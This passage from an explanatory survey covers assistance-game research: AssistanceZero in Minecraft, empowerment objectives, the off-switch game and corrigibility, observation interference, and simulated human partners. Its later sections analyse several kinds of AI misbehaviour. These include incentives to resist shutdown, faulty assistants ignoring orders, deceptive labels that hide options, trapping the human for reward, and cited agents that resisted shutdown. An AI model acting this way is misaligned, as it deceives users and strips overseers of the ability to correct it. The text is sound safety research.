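Other moves are right under several goals but not all of them. Suppose three plans have probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. A block that belongs only to the first plan has an expected value of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points, while a block that belongs to the other two has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. An assistant that commits to the most probable plan would choose the first block, even though it loses points on average. This is one reason NOPA did better with several guesses than with one.

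Working out the goal can take time. In a study with a real robot arm, Fu and colleagues measured the ratio of the time the robot spent helping to the time its language model spent inferring goals. Their robot had a higher ratio than a rival system and identified the goal more accurately.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning learned to do nothing

In Minecraft, the assistant must weigh such choices for hundreds of blocks, in games of up to 1,500 steps. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, which had worked well when the plan was visible. With PPO, the assistant plays many games with a simulated human and becomes more likely to repeat moves that led to higher rewards.

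At the start of training, the assistant can't predict the plan, so most of its blocks are wrong. Placing a block is worthwhile only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, whereas doing nothing never loses a point. PPO therefore most easily learns early on to stop building, which leaves the assistant with little further experience of when a block would have been right. Some versions only walked around or stood still. Others kept placing and breaking the same block, for a net score of zero.

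Laidlaw and colleagues then made the training signal less noisy. They removed the network's memory, rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, and added a training term that taught it which type of block belonged where. The table shows the results over 1,000 games with houses that the assistants had not seen in training. Human actions in the table are blocks that the human placed or broke.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by the assistant |
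|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own blocks | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with the extra training term | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search during play | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but it changes the game's reward. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the human from acting and then making the moves itself.

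Training PPO to predict the plan as a side task lowered the assistant's share of the house from 7.2% to 2.8% in the best version. Teaching a network to predict the goal is evidently not enough if nothing makes it use the prediction to choose its moves.

### How AssistanceZero plans

AssistanceZero is based on AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible future moves. AlphaZero can search because it is given the rules, so it can calculate the position after any move and determine who has won. An assistant can't do this, because the next state also depends on what the human does and the reward depends on the hidden plan.

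AssistanceZero therefore has a network with four outputs, two of which fill these gaps:

- **Policy:** how promising each of the assistant's possible moves looks.
- **Value:** how much reward the team can expect from now on.
- **Goal:** for each position in the world, the probability of each type of block in the finished house.
- **Human action:** the probability of each move the human might make next.

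The network receives the current blocks, the players' positions and who last changed each block, and it has a memory of earlier steps. Before each move, the program runs many short simulations. Each one goes as follows:

1. Choose a move for the assistant.
2. Draw a move for the human from the predicted probabilities.
3. Calculate the new state and estimate the reward.
4. Continue in the same way until the simulation reaches a situation that the search has not yet examined.
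5. Use the value output to estimate the remaining reward, then update the average value of every assistant move along the way.

In the first step, the program picks the move with the highest

Q(h, a) + c × π(a ∣ h) × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to a)

Here h is the history of play, Q is the average result of move a so far, π is the policy output and c is a constant. The second part is a bonus that favours promising moves the search has rarely tried. Suppose c is 1 and two moves each have a policy probability of 0.5. After 16 simulations, the move tried 15 times gets a bonus of 0.5 × 4 / 16 = 0.125, and the move tried once gets 0.5 × 4 / 2 = 1. When the simulations end, the program favours the moves it has visited most.

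To estimate the reward, the program averages over the goals:

estimated reward = Σ over θ of R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) × (predicted probability of θ)

The program can compute this sum without going through all 10^400 possible houses, because whether a block is right depends only on what the plan contains at that position. It needs only the probabilities for that position. If a stone block belongs there with probability 0.6 and nothing does with probability 0.4, placing the stone is worth 0.2 points, as in the opening example.

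Waiting can also be the better choice. If the assistant waits in a simulation, the program samples a human move and runs the network again on the longer history. The simulated move may raise the probability of the stone to 0.95, and placing it then would be worth 0.9. Unlike the shortcut, the search doesn't assume that one turn removes all uncertainty.

When the program estimates rewards, it scores the human's simulated move using goal probabilities updated after that move, because a person who can see the plan usually places blocks where they belong. It scores the assistant's own move using the probabilities from before the move, because the assistant's guess is not evidence about the plan.

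### The training loss

After each round of play, the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce a weighted sum of five errors:

| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Difference between the policy output and the moves the search preferred | 1 |
| Value | Squared difference between the predicted and the actual reward | 0.01 |
| Goal | −log of the probability given to the true plan | 3 |
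| Change in goal prediction | Difference from the prediction made when the step was first played | Rises from 0 to 30 |
| Human action | −log of the probability given to the human's actual move | 1 |

Using natural logarithms, the goal term is 0.51 when the network gave the true block a probability of 0.6, and 0.11 when it gave 0.9. The true plan is available during training because the simulator chose it. Unlike PPO's reward signal, the goal term therefore gives the network clear feedback about the goal at every step, including those where the assistant did nothing.

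The fourth term keeps the goal predictions from following the most recent houses too closely. Each training round covers only 64 steps in each of 256 parallel games, so the same houses can stay in use for more than 20 rounds. In a separate test, removing this term reduced the assistant's share of the house from 25.2% to 18.1%. Removing memory reduced the share to about zero, although it had slightly helped PPO, probably because PPO never learned to predict the plan well enough for memory to be useful.

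Switching off AssistanceZero's search during play made no difference. By then, the policy output had learned to choose the kinds of moves that the search would select, so AssistanceZero's advantage comes from its training rather than from extra computation at each move.

### Comparison with learning by imitation

Laidlaw and colleagues next compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that learn by imitation, as many commercial assistants do at first. They used a more realistic human model, chosen from eight candidates.

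The "pretrained" assistant learned to predict the next move from 10,000 simulated games in which a model of a human player built alone. It acted mainly when it was confident of the human's next move. The "fine-tuned" assistant started from the pretrained network and learned to imitate an experienced player who had helped people build without seeing the plan.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by the assistant |
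|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the human 66 actions, or 27%, close to the share of the house it built. The imitators saved four or five actions. The difference in completed houses is barely larger than its margin of error.

The comparison is less fair to the fine-tuned assistant than to the pretrained one. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings for the fine-tuned assistant but had only nine recorded games of a person helping. AssistanceZero trained on about eight million steps of simulated play with known plans. The results show that imitating a few examples doesn't work in this game, but a much larger set of recordings might have produced a better imitator.

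The paper also doesn't compare AssistanceZero with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual next stage of chatbot training, in which people rate the assistant's responses. More than half of an assistant's actions in Minecraft are usually movement, and raters would struggle to tell whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up.

### The study with people

Sixteen people then each built a different house five times. The houses were new to all the assistants. After a practice round, participants built their house alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. The order of these four rounds was balanced across participants, because people get faster at building the same house. Participants didn't know which assistant they were playing with, or whether the assistants differed.

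Participants rated helpfulness from 1 to 5:

| Assistant | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 1.7 | 1.4–2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7–3.5 |
| Expert human | 4.0 | 3.5–4.5 |

Participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than they did alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test). Laidlaw and colleagues describe AssistanceZero's ratings as nearly as high as the expert's, but also call the remaining performance gap sizeable. "Sizeable" fits the ratings better, since AssistanceZero's were about 60% of the way from the fine-tuned assistant's to the expert's.

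Participants were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After they broke one or two wrong blocks, it broke others, which nobody had programmed it to do. A person who can see the plan rarely breaks a block that belongs there, so the network lowers the probability that the broken block is part of the plan. Because walls in the training houses tend to have level tops, it also lowers the probability of the neighbouring blocks, and breaking each of them then has a positive expected reward. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' videos, the assistant continues a roof that the human started, leaving the human free to work elsewhere.

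One limitation is that participants built the same house repeatedly. By the third or fourth attempt, they knew it well and may have built it more steadily, and so more predictably, than someone building it for the first time. The balanced order makes the comparison between assistants fair, but the results don't show how well any of them would help a newcomer.

### What has followed in 2026

*Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) applies the same kind of tree search to conversations in which an assistant has to identify what a user is looking for. Each point in the tree represents a belief about the user's goal. The planner's reward includes a bonus for reducing uncertainty, a penalty for every turn and a penalty for committing to the wrong answer. The two penalties correspond to the 0.3 and the −1 in the opening calculation. To reduce computation, the planner predicts the user's answers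 by looking up the properties of the remaining candidates instead of calling a language model.

Suh and colleagues instead trained language models to serve hidden aims using GRPO, a relative of PPO, without a search or a separate goal prediction. The assistants improved, so such algorithms don't always fail when the goal is hidden, even though PPO did in Minecraft. One plausible reason for the difference is that a language model can already make reasonable guesses about what a user wants, so its first attempts sometimes earn a good reward, whereas the Minecraft assistant began with random moves.

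### Keeping the human's options open

AssistanceZero needs a collection of possible goals to learn from. In another approach, the assistant tries to increase the human's influence over what happens next, without inferring their goal. Researchers call this influence *empowerment* and measure it in bits. Suppose a person is in a room with four doors, three of them locked. They have only one way out, so their choice of exit carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the assistant unlocks one door, they have two options and 1 bit. If it unlocks all three, they have four options and 2 bits.

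Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's original definition, from 2005, is the greatest influence a person could have if they chose their actions for that purpose. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead measured the influence of the actions the person actually takes:

effective empowerment = E[ Σ over t of γ^t × I(a_t^H; s⁺ ∣ s_t) ]

The mutual information I measures how much the human's action a_t^H reveals about a later state s⁺, given the current state. It is 2 bits if people use all four doors equally often, and 0 if everyone always takes the same door, even when all the doors are unlocked.

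To estimate this, the method learns two predictions of the future, one that takes the human's current action into account and one that doesn't. The assistant's reward is the logarithm of their ratio. If the first prediction gives a later state a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.2, the reward is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the action makes no difference, the ratio is 1 and the reward is 0.

Myers and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the human's average reward has a minimum proportional to the square root of effective empowerment. The proof assumes that the human can reach every state, that the assistant looks far enough ahead, and that the human's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The last condition rarely holds in practice. There are far more ways to scatter blocks at random than to build a sensible house, for example, but few people want scattered blocks.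 The minimum also applies only to the average over goals, so a person with a particular goal could earn less.

They tested the method in three Overcooked kitchens with a simulated human that had learned from recordings of people:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Earlier empowerment method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
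| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method scored highest in all three kitchens. But the assistant that inferred rewards did no better than a random one in two of them and much worse in the third. The comparison therefore shows that empowerment can beat poor goal inference, but it provides little evidence about how empowerment would compare with a better version.

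In one game in the ring-shaped kitchen, such an assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was already nearly full. This increased the effect of the human's action, but an assistant that knew the goal was to serve soup quickly would probably have finished filling the nearly full pot first.

### Stopping where the human has a decision to make

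*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often start with useful code, then continue into a part where they have to guess what the programmer wants. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable part and stop.

For each unfinished program in the training data, it finds the longest continuation that satisfies

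−log₂ P(continuation ∣ program so far) < η

where a language model that hasn't seen the task description estimates the probability. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.4. The first three together have a probability of 0.90, and all four have a probability of 0.36. With η = 0.32, the limit is 2^(−0.32), or about 0.80, so the assistant learns to stop after three.

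Writing predictable text gives the programmer little influence over the program, so the assistant may as well write it. This connects predictability to empowerment only loosely, because unpredictability is just an upper limit on influence. A variable's name, for example, can be hard to predict and still have no effect on what the program does.

When a language model simulated the programmer, Empower raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over an assistant trained on ordinary continuations. In a double-blind study, eighteen people then compared Empower with an untrained assistant limited to short suggestions.

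| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Participants preferred Empower 78% of the time (p = 0.015). They also chose it as more relevant 61% of the time, though this difference wasn't significant. Each person accepted an estimated 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant, and Empower's were about half as long. People thus preferred the assistant that probably wrote less of their code. The study measured what they liked and accepted, not how much faster they finished.

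The version in the user study was also much less cautious than the one in the simulation. It used η = 4, which allows continuations with a probability as low as 1/16, because people in a pilot study tended to prefer that setting. The user study is therefore evidence for stopping earlier than an ordinary assistant does, but not for stopping at the first real uncertainty.

Empower and the pretrained Minecraft assistant both acted mainly when they could predict the human, but the Minecraft assistant saved almost nothing. Their results may differ because code contains long stretches of routine text that a programmer can accept with one keystroke.

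### Influence that serves no goal

Giving a person more influence doesn't always help them more. Suppose an assistant can give someone one of two control panels. The first sets the wallpaper, which the person doesn't care about, to any of 16 colours. The second has a button for tea and a button for coffee. The wallpaper panel gives log₂ 16 = 4 bits of influence and the drinks panel only 1, so an assistant that maximises empowerment would choose the wallpaper panel.

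*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that such a gap can be arbitrarily large. Measuring the influence of people's actual behaviour doesn't remove the problem, because someone may adjust the wallpaper regardless of which drink they want. In the paper's second example, a panel's wires are crossed so that the tea button brings coffee and the coffee button brings tea. An observer who knows this can still tell what the person wanted, so the buttons carry as much information as before, but a person who trusts the labels never gets the right drink.

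They therefore recommend measuring how likely the person is to reach each goal they might have. For each candidate goal g, C_g is the probability that the person would achieve g if they tried. The person's power is

log₂ Σ over g of C_g^ζ

where ζ ≥ 1 sets how strongly the measure favours reliable success. If tea and coffee are the only candidate goals, the working panel scores log₂ 2 = 1. The wallpaper and the crossed panel both score log₂ 0, or minus infinity. In random simulated environments, empowerment and this measure were correlated, but they agreed on the best state only about half the time.

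This measure again requires a list of goals, but the assistant doesn't have to guess which one the person has. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also criticises the original measure for ignoring goals and the limits of human rationality. It hypothesises that an assistant can be safe and useful without knowing a person's particular goal.

### When inference does better

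*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) is the source of the earlier empowerment method in the kitchen comparison. It found that goal inference was preferable when the list of possible goals was short and correct, but empowerment did better when the list was long or wrong. An assistant using empowerment could not outperform one that knew the goal, but it raised people's success rate when they steered a simulated vehicle-like system.

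The opening calculation suggests why. Empowerment helps in ways that are useful under many goals, such as opening doors and clearing obstacles, but it makes no use of the assistant's growing confidence about the goal. When an assistant is 95% sure of a block, placing it is worth 0.9 points, and an assistant that only keeps options open gives up those points.

Empowerment can also work against a goal that reduces a person's options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that maximised the family's options would have a reason to discourage them from having the child. Finishing a house raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because the builder no longer wants to move blocks that are in their final place.

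An assistant can infer goals and still leave the human in control. In the block game with the tall and low shapes, the human can have 0 bits of influence over the final shape with the literal assistant, but has 1 bit with the pragmatic one. This influence, called empowerment, could therefore be used to test whether an assistant has become too fixed in its guesses.

### Effects on people outside the team

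Both kinds of assistant can harm someone whose goals aren't part of the score. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in a 5×5 grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walked to a series of target squares, and the assistant helped only the user. Each row of the table shows how often, across 100 layouts, the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that moved at random.

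| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two objectives was significant only in the last two rows. When the goal-inferring assistant could freeze the bystander, it did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The empowerment assistant already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing them.

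The researchers also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original empowerment assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, the new one increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user earned significantly less reward.

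## When the assistant should ask, defer or stay out of the way

An assistant that acts on a good guess will sometimes be wrong, and the person then has to be able to stop it. But a robot that has to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Supporters of assistance games argue, following *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), that an assistant that is unsure of the goal has a reason to let people switch it off.

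### The off-switch game

The assistant is considering an action worth U points to both players, while being off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch, propose the action and wait for the human to approve it or switch the assistant off, or switch itself off.

Suppose the action's value, U, is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 points on average, the same as switching off. If the human always judges correctly, proposing the action is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 points, because the human blocks the bad cases. The assistant therefore gains half a point on average by letting the human switch it off.

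If the assistant believes the action is good with probability p, acting is worth 2p − 1. A human who makes the wrong decision with probability e approves a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e. When p is at least one half, the incentive to defer is the difference:

(p − e) − (2p − 1) = 1 − p − e

The assistant should defer only if the human's error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong.

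| Assistant's confidence | Human never errs | Human errs 10% of the time | Human errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 99% | 0.01 | −0.09 | −0.19 |

The first column is never negative, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any belief about U. At the other extreme, a human who decides at random gives the assistant no information about U. The paper's example of when not to defer is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

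*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) gives the exact limit for when the assistant defers, assuming that the human follows the Boltzmann model and the assistant's belief about U has a normal distribution. The assistant defers if |μ| ≤ βσ²/2, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its belief and a higher β means a more reliable human. If μ and σ are both 1, β must be at least 2 for the assistant to defer. If the assistant learns more and σ falls to 0.5 while μ stays at 1, β must be at least 8.

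Designers can't fix this by making the assistant as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the team scored highest when the assistant's uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty made the assistant defer more readily but propose worse actions, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from.

The game also has no penalty for taking up the human's attention. If every proposal lost 0.1 points, each number in the table would fall by 0.1, and an assistant that is 90% sure would gain nothing by asking even a perfect judge. Clarifying questions in a conversation involve the same trade-off.

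### How little error it takes

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) considers an assistant that can book an expensive hotel. The assistant believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 points to the user, with all values equally likely, so it is 90% sure that the user wants it. Booking at once is worth 40 points on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if the answer is always right, but 40.5 − 41ε if it is wrong with probability ε. Once ε exceeds about 1.2%, the assistant does better by booking without asking. The limit is so low because a mistaken refusal loses 45 points on average, while a correct one saves only 5. Mishearing alone could produce that many errors, and people sometimes deceive themselves about what they want.

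Learning the user's answer doesn't require deferring to it. If the assistant were free to ignore the answer, asking would never lower its expected score. But with ε at 2%, it would still value the booking at about 2.8 points after a refusal, so it would ask and then book anyway.

Neth grants that this is sensible if the assistant's starting beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch result was supposed to protect people when designers fail to specify the right reward. If deference depends on the assistant's starting beliefs, designers have to get those right instead, which may be just as hard.

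### When the assistant's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens after a programming error. An assistant can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action either earns 2 points or loses 50. In one of every ten assistants, a sign error changes the formula to 2 + 52θ.

A faulty assistant is unsure whether the risky action is worth 2 points or 54. It is uncertain about θ, as the theory requires, but both values are better than the safe action or shutting down, so no order from the human can change its decision. The disaster happens in 5% of games and lowers the average score by 2.5 points, more than the best possible outcome earns. Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same failure.

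Suppose the designers instead program the assistant to obey every shutdown order, whatever it believes. The human can order the safe action and shut down any assistant that takes the risky path, for an average of 0.9 points. But a faulty assistant will bypass the point where the button works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes working assistants shut down too. A reward exactly equal to what the assistant expects to lose by shutting down works if avoiding the button carries a small penalty, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial gain. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify separately and that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove.

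The assistant's model can also leave out something the person cares about. Hadfield-Menell described simulations of this on the AXRP podcast. In each round of the "obedience game", a human recommends one of ten actions, and the assistant can take it or choose another. An assistant that weighed the advice against its own estimates scored higher than one that always obeyed, provided it knew every feature that mattered to the human. Adding irrelevant features did little harm because the assistant learned to ignore them. When too many relevant features were missing, it could become confidently wrong, and it sometimes disobeyed in the first round. Hadfield-Menell concluded that an assistant should obey, at least for a long initial period, unless its designers have good reason to think they have identified the features that matter.

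One proposed safeguard makes the assistant obey for a fixed number of steps and then check how well its model predicted the human's orders. If the predictions were poor, it keeps obeying. Carey describes a case where this check fails. Suppose the assistant can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, so it records both as the same action and always carries out the bad one. Its predictions look perfect, and after the trial period it does the wrong thing indefinitely.

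Even when the reward model is correct, the human may be unable to correct the assistant, because a literal assistant may start with a belief that favors one goal so strongly that no move available to the human can overturn it.

### An assistant that has learned all it can

If the assistant's model is right, the assistant becomes more certain as it watches its partner, and its incentive to defer shrinks. With a human who errs 2% of the time in the ±1 game, the incentive disappears at 98% confidence. This is known as the problem of fully updated deference. According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation MIRI raised it as an objection to the research programme of CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The essay's example is an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only which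 colour that is. It has a reason to listen to people about the colour, but not about whether to make paperclips.

The assistant might stop deferring before it has finished learning. If the human errs 10% of the time, deferring in the ±1 game is worth 0.4 points. An assistant that could disable its switch, learn the action's true value by watching the person in other situations, and then decide would get 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game, in which the human's decision is the only source of information. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this as a third condition for deference, along with well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

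Defenders of the framework have several replies. One is to accept the conclusion, since an assistant that really has learned what the person wants serves that person by refusing a mistaken order, just as the car serves the toddler by driving on. Another, from a footnote to the original paper, is that an assistant can know the goal without knowing all the facts. A person may know that a plan will end in disaster because of something the assistant hasn't seen, so the switch remains useful even when the goal is certain. Hadfield-Menell also argued on AXRP that working out what one wants takes time and effort, so part of the goal would stay unknown even in optimal play.

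The argument from missing facts seems the strongest of these, though it applies only while the person knows something relevant that the assistant doesn't. Permanent uncertainty gives the assistant a reason to defer only if a veto would reduce that uncertainty, and people who haven't worked out what they want can't supply that information. Accepting the conclusion is reasonable if the assistant is right, but the assistant's confidence doesn't show that it is, since Carey's faulty assistant is just as sure that the risky action is best. People want an off switch mainly for badly designed assistants, but the off-switch result explains only why a well-designed one would accept correction while it learns.

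### When each player sees something different

Even with a perfectly rational human and a correct model, the best assistant sometimes acts without asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an assistant that has code for deleting some files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

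| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human must decide from the version alone and should refuse on 1.0 and approve on 2.0, which averages (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1 point. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 points.

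The problem goes away if the assistant can tell the human which code it has. The human can then approve only the two combinations that work, which earns an average of 2 points. But Garber and colleagues prove that in some games, giving the human more information, or letting the players exchange a limited number of messages, makes the assistant defer less often.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference an objective in its own right instead of relying on uncertainty to produce it. The assistant has five separate objectives in strict order of priority, with deference first and the task last. The paper proves that such an assistant defers in one round of a partially observable off-switch game. Putting deference first lowers the score whenever asking isn't the best move. An assistant that always asked in the file-deletion game would give up 0.75 points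 on average.

### Blocking what the human can see

An assistant with private information may also have a reason to limit what the human sees, even though it fully shares the human's goal. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines an action as interfering with observations if another action would have the same effects and reward but tell the human more. The paper identifies three reasons to interfere, which a simplified form of its software examples can illustrate. A person picks a version of a program from an on-screen list. The assistant can edit the list but can't talk.

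**The assistant knows something the person doesn't.** Three versions are available, but only one works on this computer, and only the assistant knows which. Installing the one that works earns 1 point. If the person sees all three, they have to guess and earn a third of a point on average. If the assistant hides the two that don't work, the person earns the full point.

Suppose the assistant will later have to install another program by itself and will earn 1 point for choosing the kind the person prefers, fast or stable. Both versions on today's list are stable and differ only in a detail worth 0.1 points. If the list is accurate, the person picks the better version and the assistant has to guess later, for an expected 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 points. If the assistant falsely labels one version as fast, the person's choice reveals which kind they prefer. They get the better version only half the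 time, but the assistant's later choice is certain to be right, for an expected 0.05 + 1 = 1.05 points.

**The person makes mistakes.** One of two versions is better, by either 1 or 7 points with equal probability. The full notes give the size of the difference, while a summary only identifies the better version, so a person who reads only the summary expects a difference of 4 points. A person who follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 chooses correctly 73% of the time when the difference is 1, 98% when it is 4 and 99.9% when it is 7. They earn 3.86 points on average with the full notes and 3.93 with the summary. Which one helps more depends on the person. With β = 0.1, they earn 2.60 points with the full notes and 2.39 with the summary.

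In all three cases, the assistant is trying to raise the person's score. The false label is still deceptive in the ordinary sense, because a person who trusts it will believe something untrue.

### When the whole policy is informative

More reassuringly, Emmons and colleagues also prove that every game of this kind has at least one optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy, taken as a whole, doesn't interfere with observations.

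A person who knows that the assistant hides exactly the versions that don't work learns more from the short list than from the full one. The policy as a whole is therefore informative, even though hiding two versions removes information when that action is considered alone. The proof starts with an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant withholds something, then replaces the assistant's policy with a more informative one. The score doesn't fall, because the human can ignore the extra information and act as before.

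The theorem guarantees that such a pair exists, but not that people would play their half of it. In the false-label case, the honest alternative requires the person to follow a code, choosing the first entry if they like fast programs and the second if they like stable ones, regardless of which one they would rather install today. Nobody would do this without a prior agreement. The theorem also assumes that the human plays optimally, so it doesn't cover a person who makes Boltzmann errors.

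Letting the players talk is more practical. If the assistant can say which version works, it no longer needs to hide the others, and if the person can state their preference, the false label is unnecessary. Emmons and colleagues caution that messages take time and that people may misunderstand them. Communication also doesn't remove the incentive that comes from human error, which can arise even when neither player has private information.

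In one simulated game, a person chooses one of five products and the assistant can hide some of them. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four, which left the person no choice. When the person was more reliable, hiding too many products wasted information that only the person had. An assistant with more private information did best by hiding more products.

### Crowding out the human

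A badly chosen reward can also lead an assistant to take over, which is why Laidlaw and colleagues thought it dangerous to reward their Minecraft assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. Suppose, for example, that a house needs 100 more blocks. If both players build freely, the human places 60 and the assistant 40. If the assistant traps the human behind a wall, it has time to place 70. The shared score falls from 100 to 70, but the assistant's own reward rises from 40 to 70. If the assistant were rewarded for the shared score, it would have no reason to build the wall.

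This is an argument about incentives, and their experiment shows no sign of the behaviour. But the assistant built so little of the house that it may have been too weak to get in the way.

### What has been tested with people

None of the results about off switches or interference comes from an experiment with people. Most are proofs or worked examples, and the obedience game and the product game used simulated humans. Emmons and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. Agrawal and colleagues cite studies in which real language-model agents resisted shutdown to finish a task, even after explicit instructions to allow it. Those agents had been given a task, so the studies provide little evidence about assistants that are uncertain of the goal.

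The closest evidence from a game with people is the Minecraft study, where the assistant learned from participants' corrections. This supports the claim that an uncertain assistant can be correctable, at least when mistakes are small and easy to undo. But the assistant never had to ask permission, and there was no off switch for it to protect or disable. A version in which players approve or veto each block would measure how often people wrongly refuse help or let a mistake through, the error rate required for the off-switch calculation.

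## Simulated human partners for training and testing

Games with people can test an assistant, but training one takes far more games than volunteers could reasonably play. One 2026 method for Overcooked trains for 30 million steps, equivalent to 75,000 games of 400 steps. Researchers therefore replace the person with a program, called the human model. The assistant learns whatever works with that program, so if the human model never hesitates, training gives the assistant no reason to learn to wait.

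### Why copies of the assistant make poor partners

The easiest human model to build is a copy of the assistant. Training with this copy, called self-play, produced superhuman players of chess and Go. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, self-play tends towards a policy that guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who picks each option a third of the time breaks even on average, however strangely the opponent plays.

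Training with a copy of itself doesn't guarantee that an agent will work well with a different partner. For example, two cooks who meet in a narrow passage can get past each other only if both step to their own left or both step to their own right. Two copies of an agent that train together may settle on left and never collide. If one of them is then paired with someone who steps right, they will collide every time. The agent has had no practice noticing this problem because its copy never stepped right.

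Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this in Overcooked in 2019, using a simple model trained to imitate human players. Agents that had trained with copies of themselves, or in a population of agents, did very well with each other. But they did significantly worse with the human model than agents designed to play with it. Planning programs showed the same pattern, but only when the planner had the exact human model it was playing with. Real people showed the pattern too, though less strongly. The better agents gained mainly by adapting to the person's play.

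Self-play agents also fail when paired with self-play agents from other training runs. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained ten agents with the same method but different random starting points, then swapped their partners. The average score fell from 287 to 41 in the Coordination Ring kitchen, and from 200 to 10 in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve a soup alone. In another game, four agents had to reach four squares, one each, which allows 24 possible assignments. Agents that had trained together scored 990, while mixed teams scored 77.

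### Copying people, maximising reward, or both

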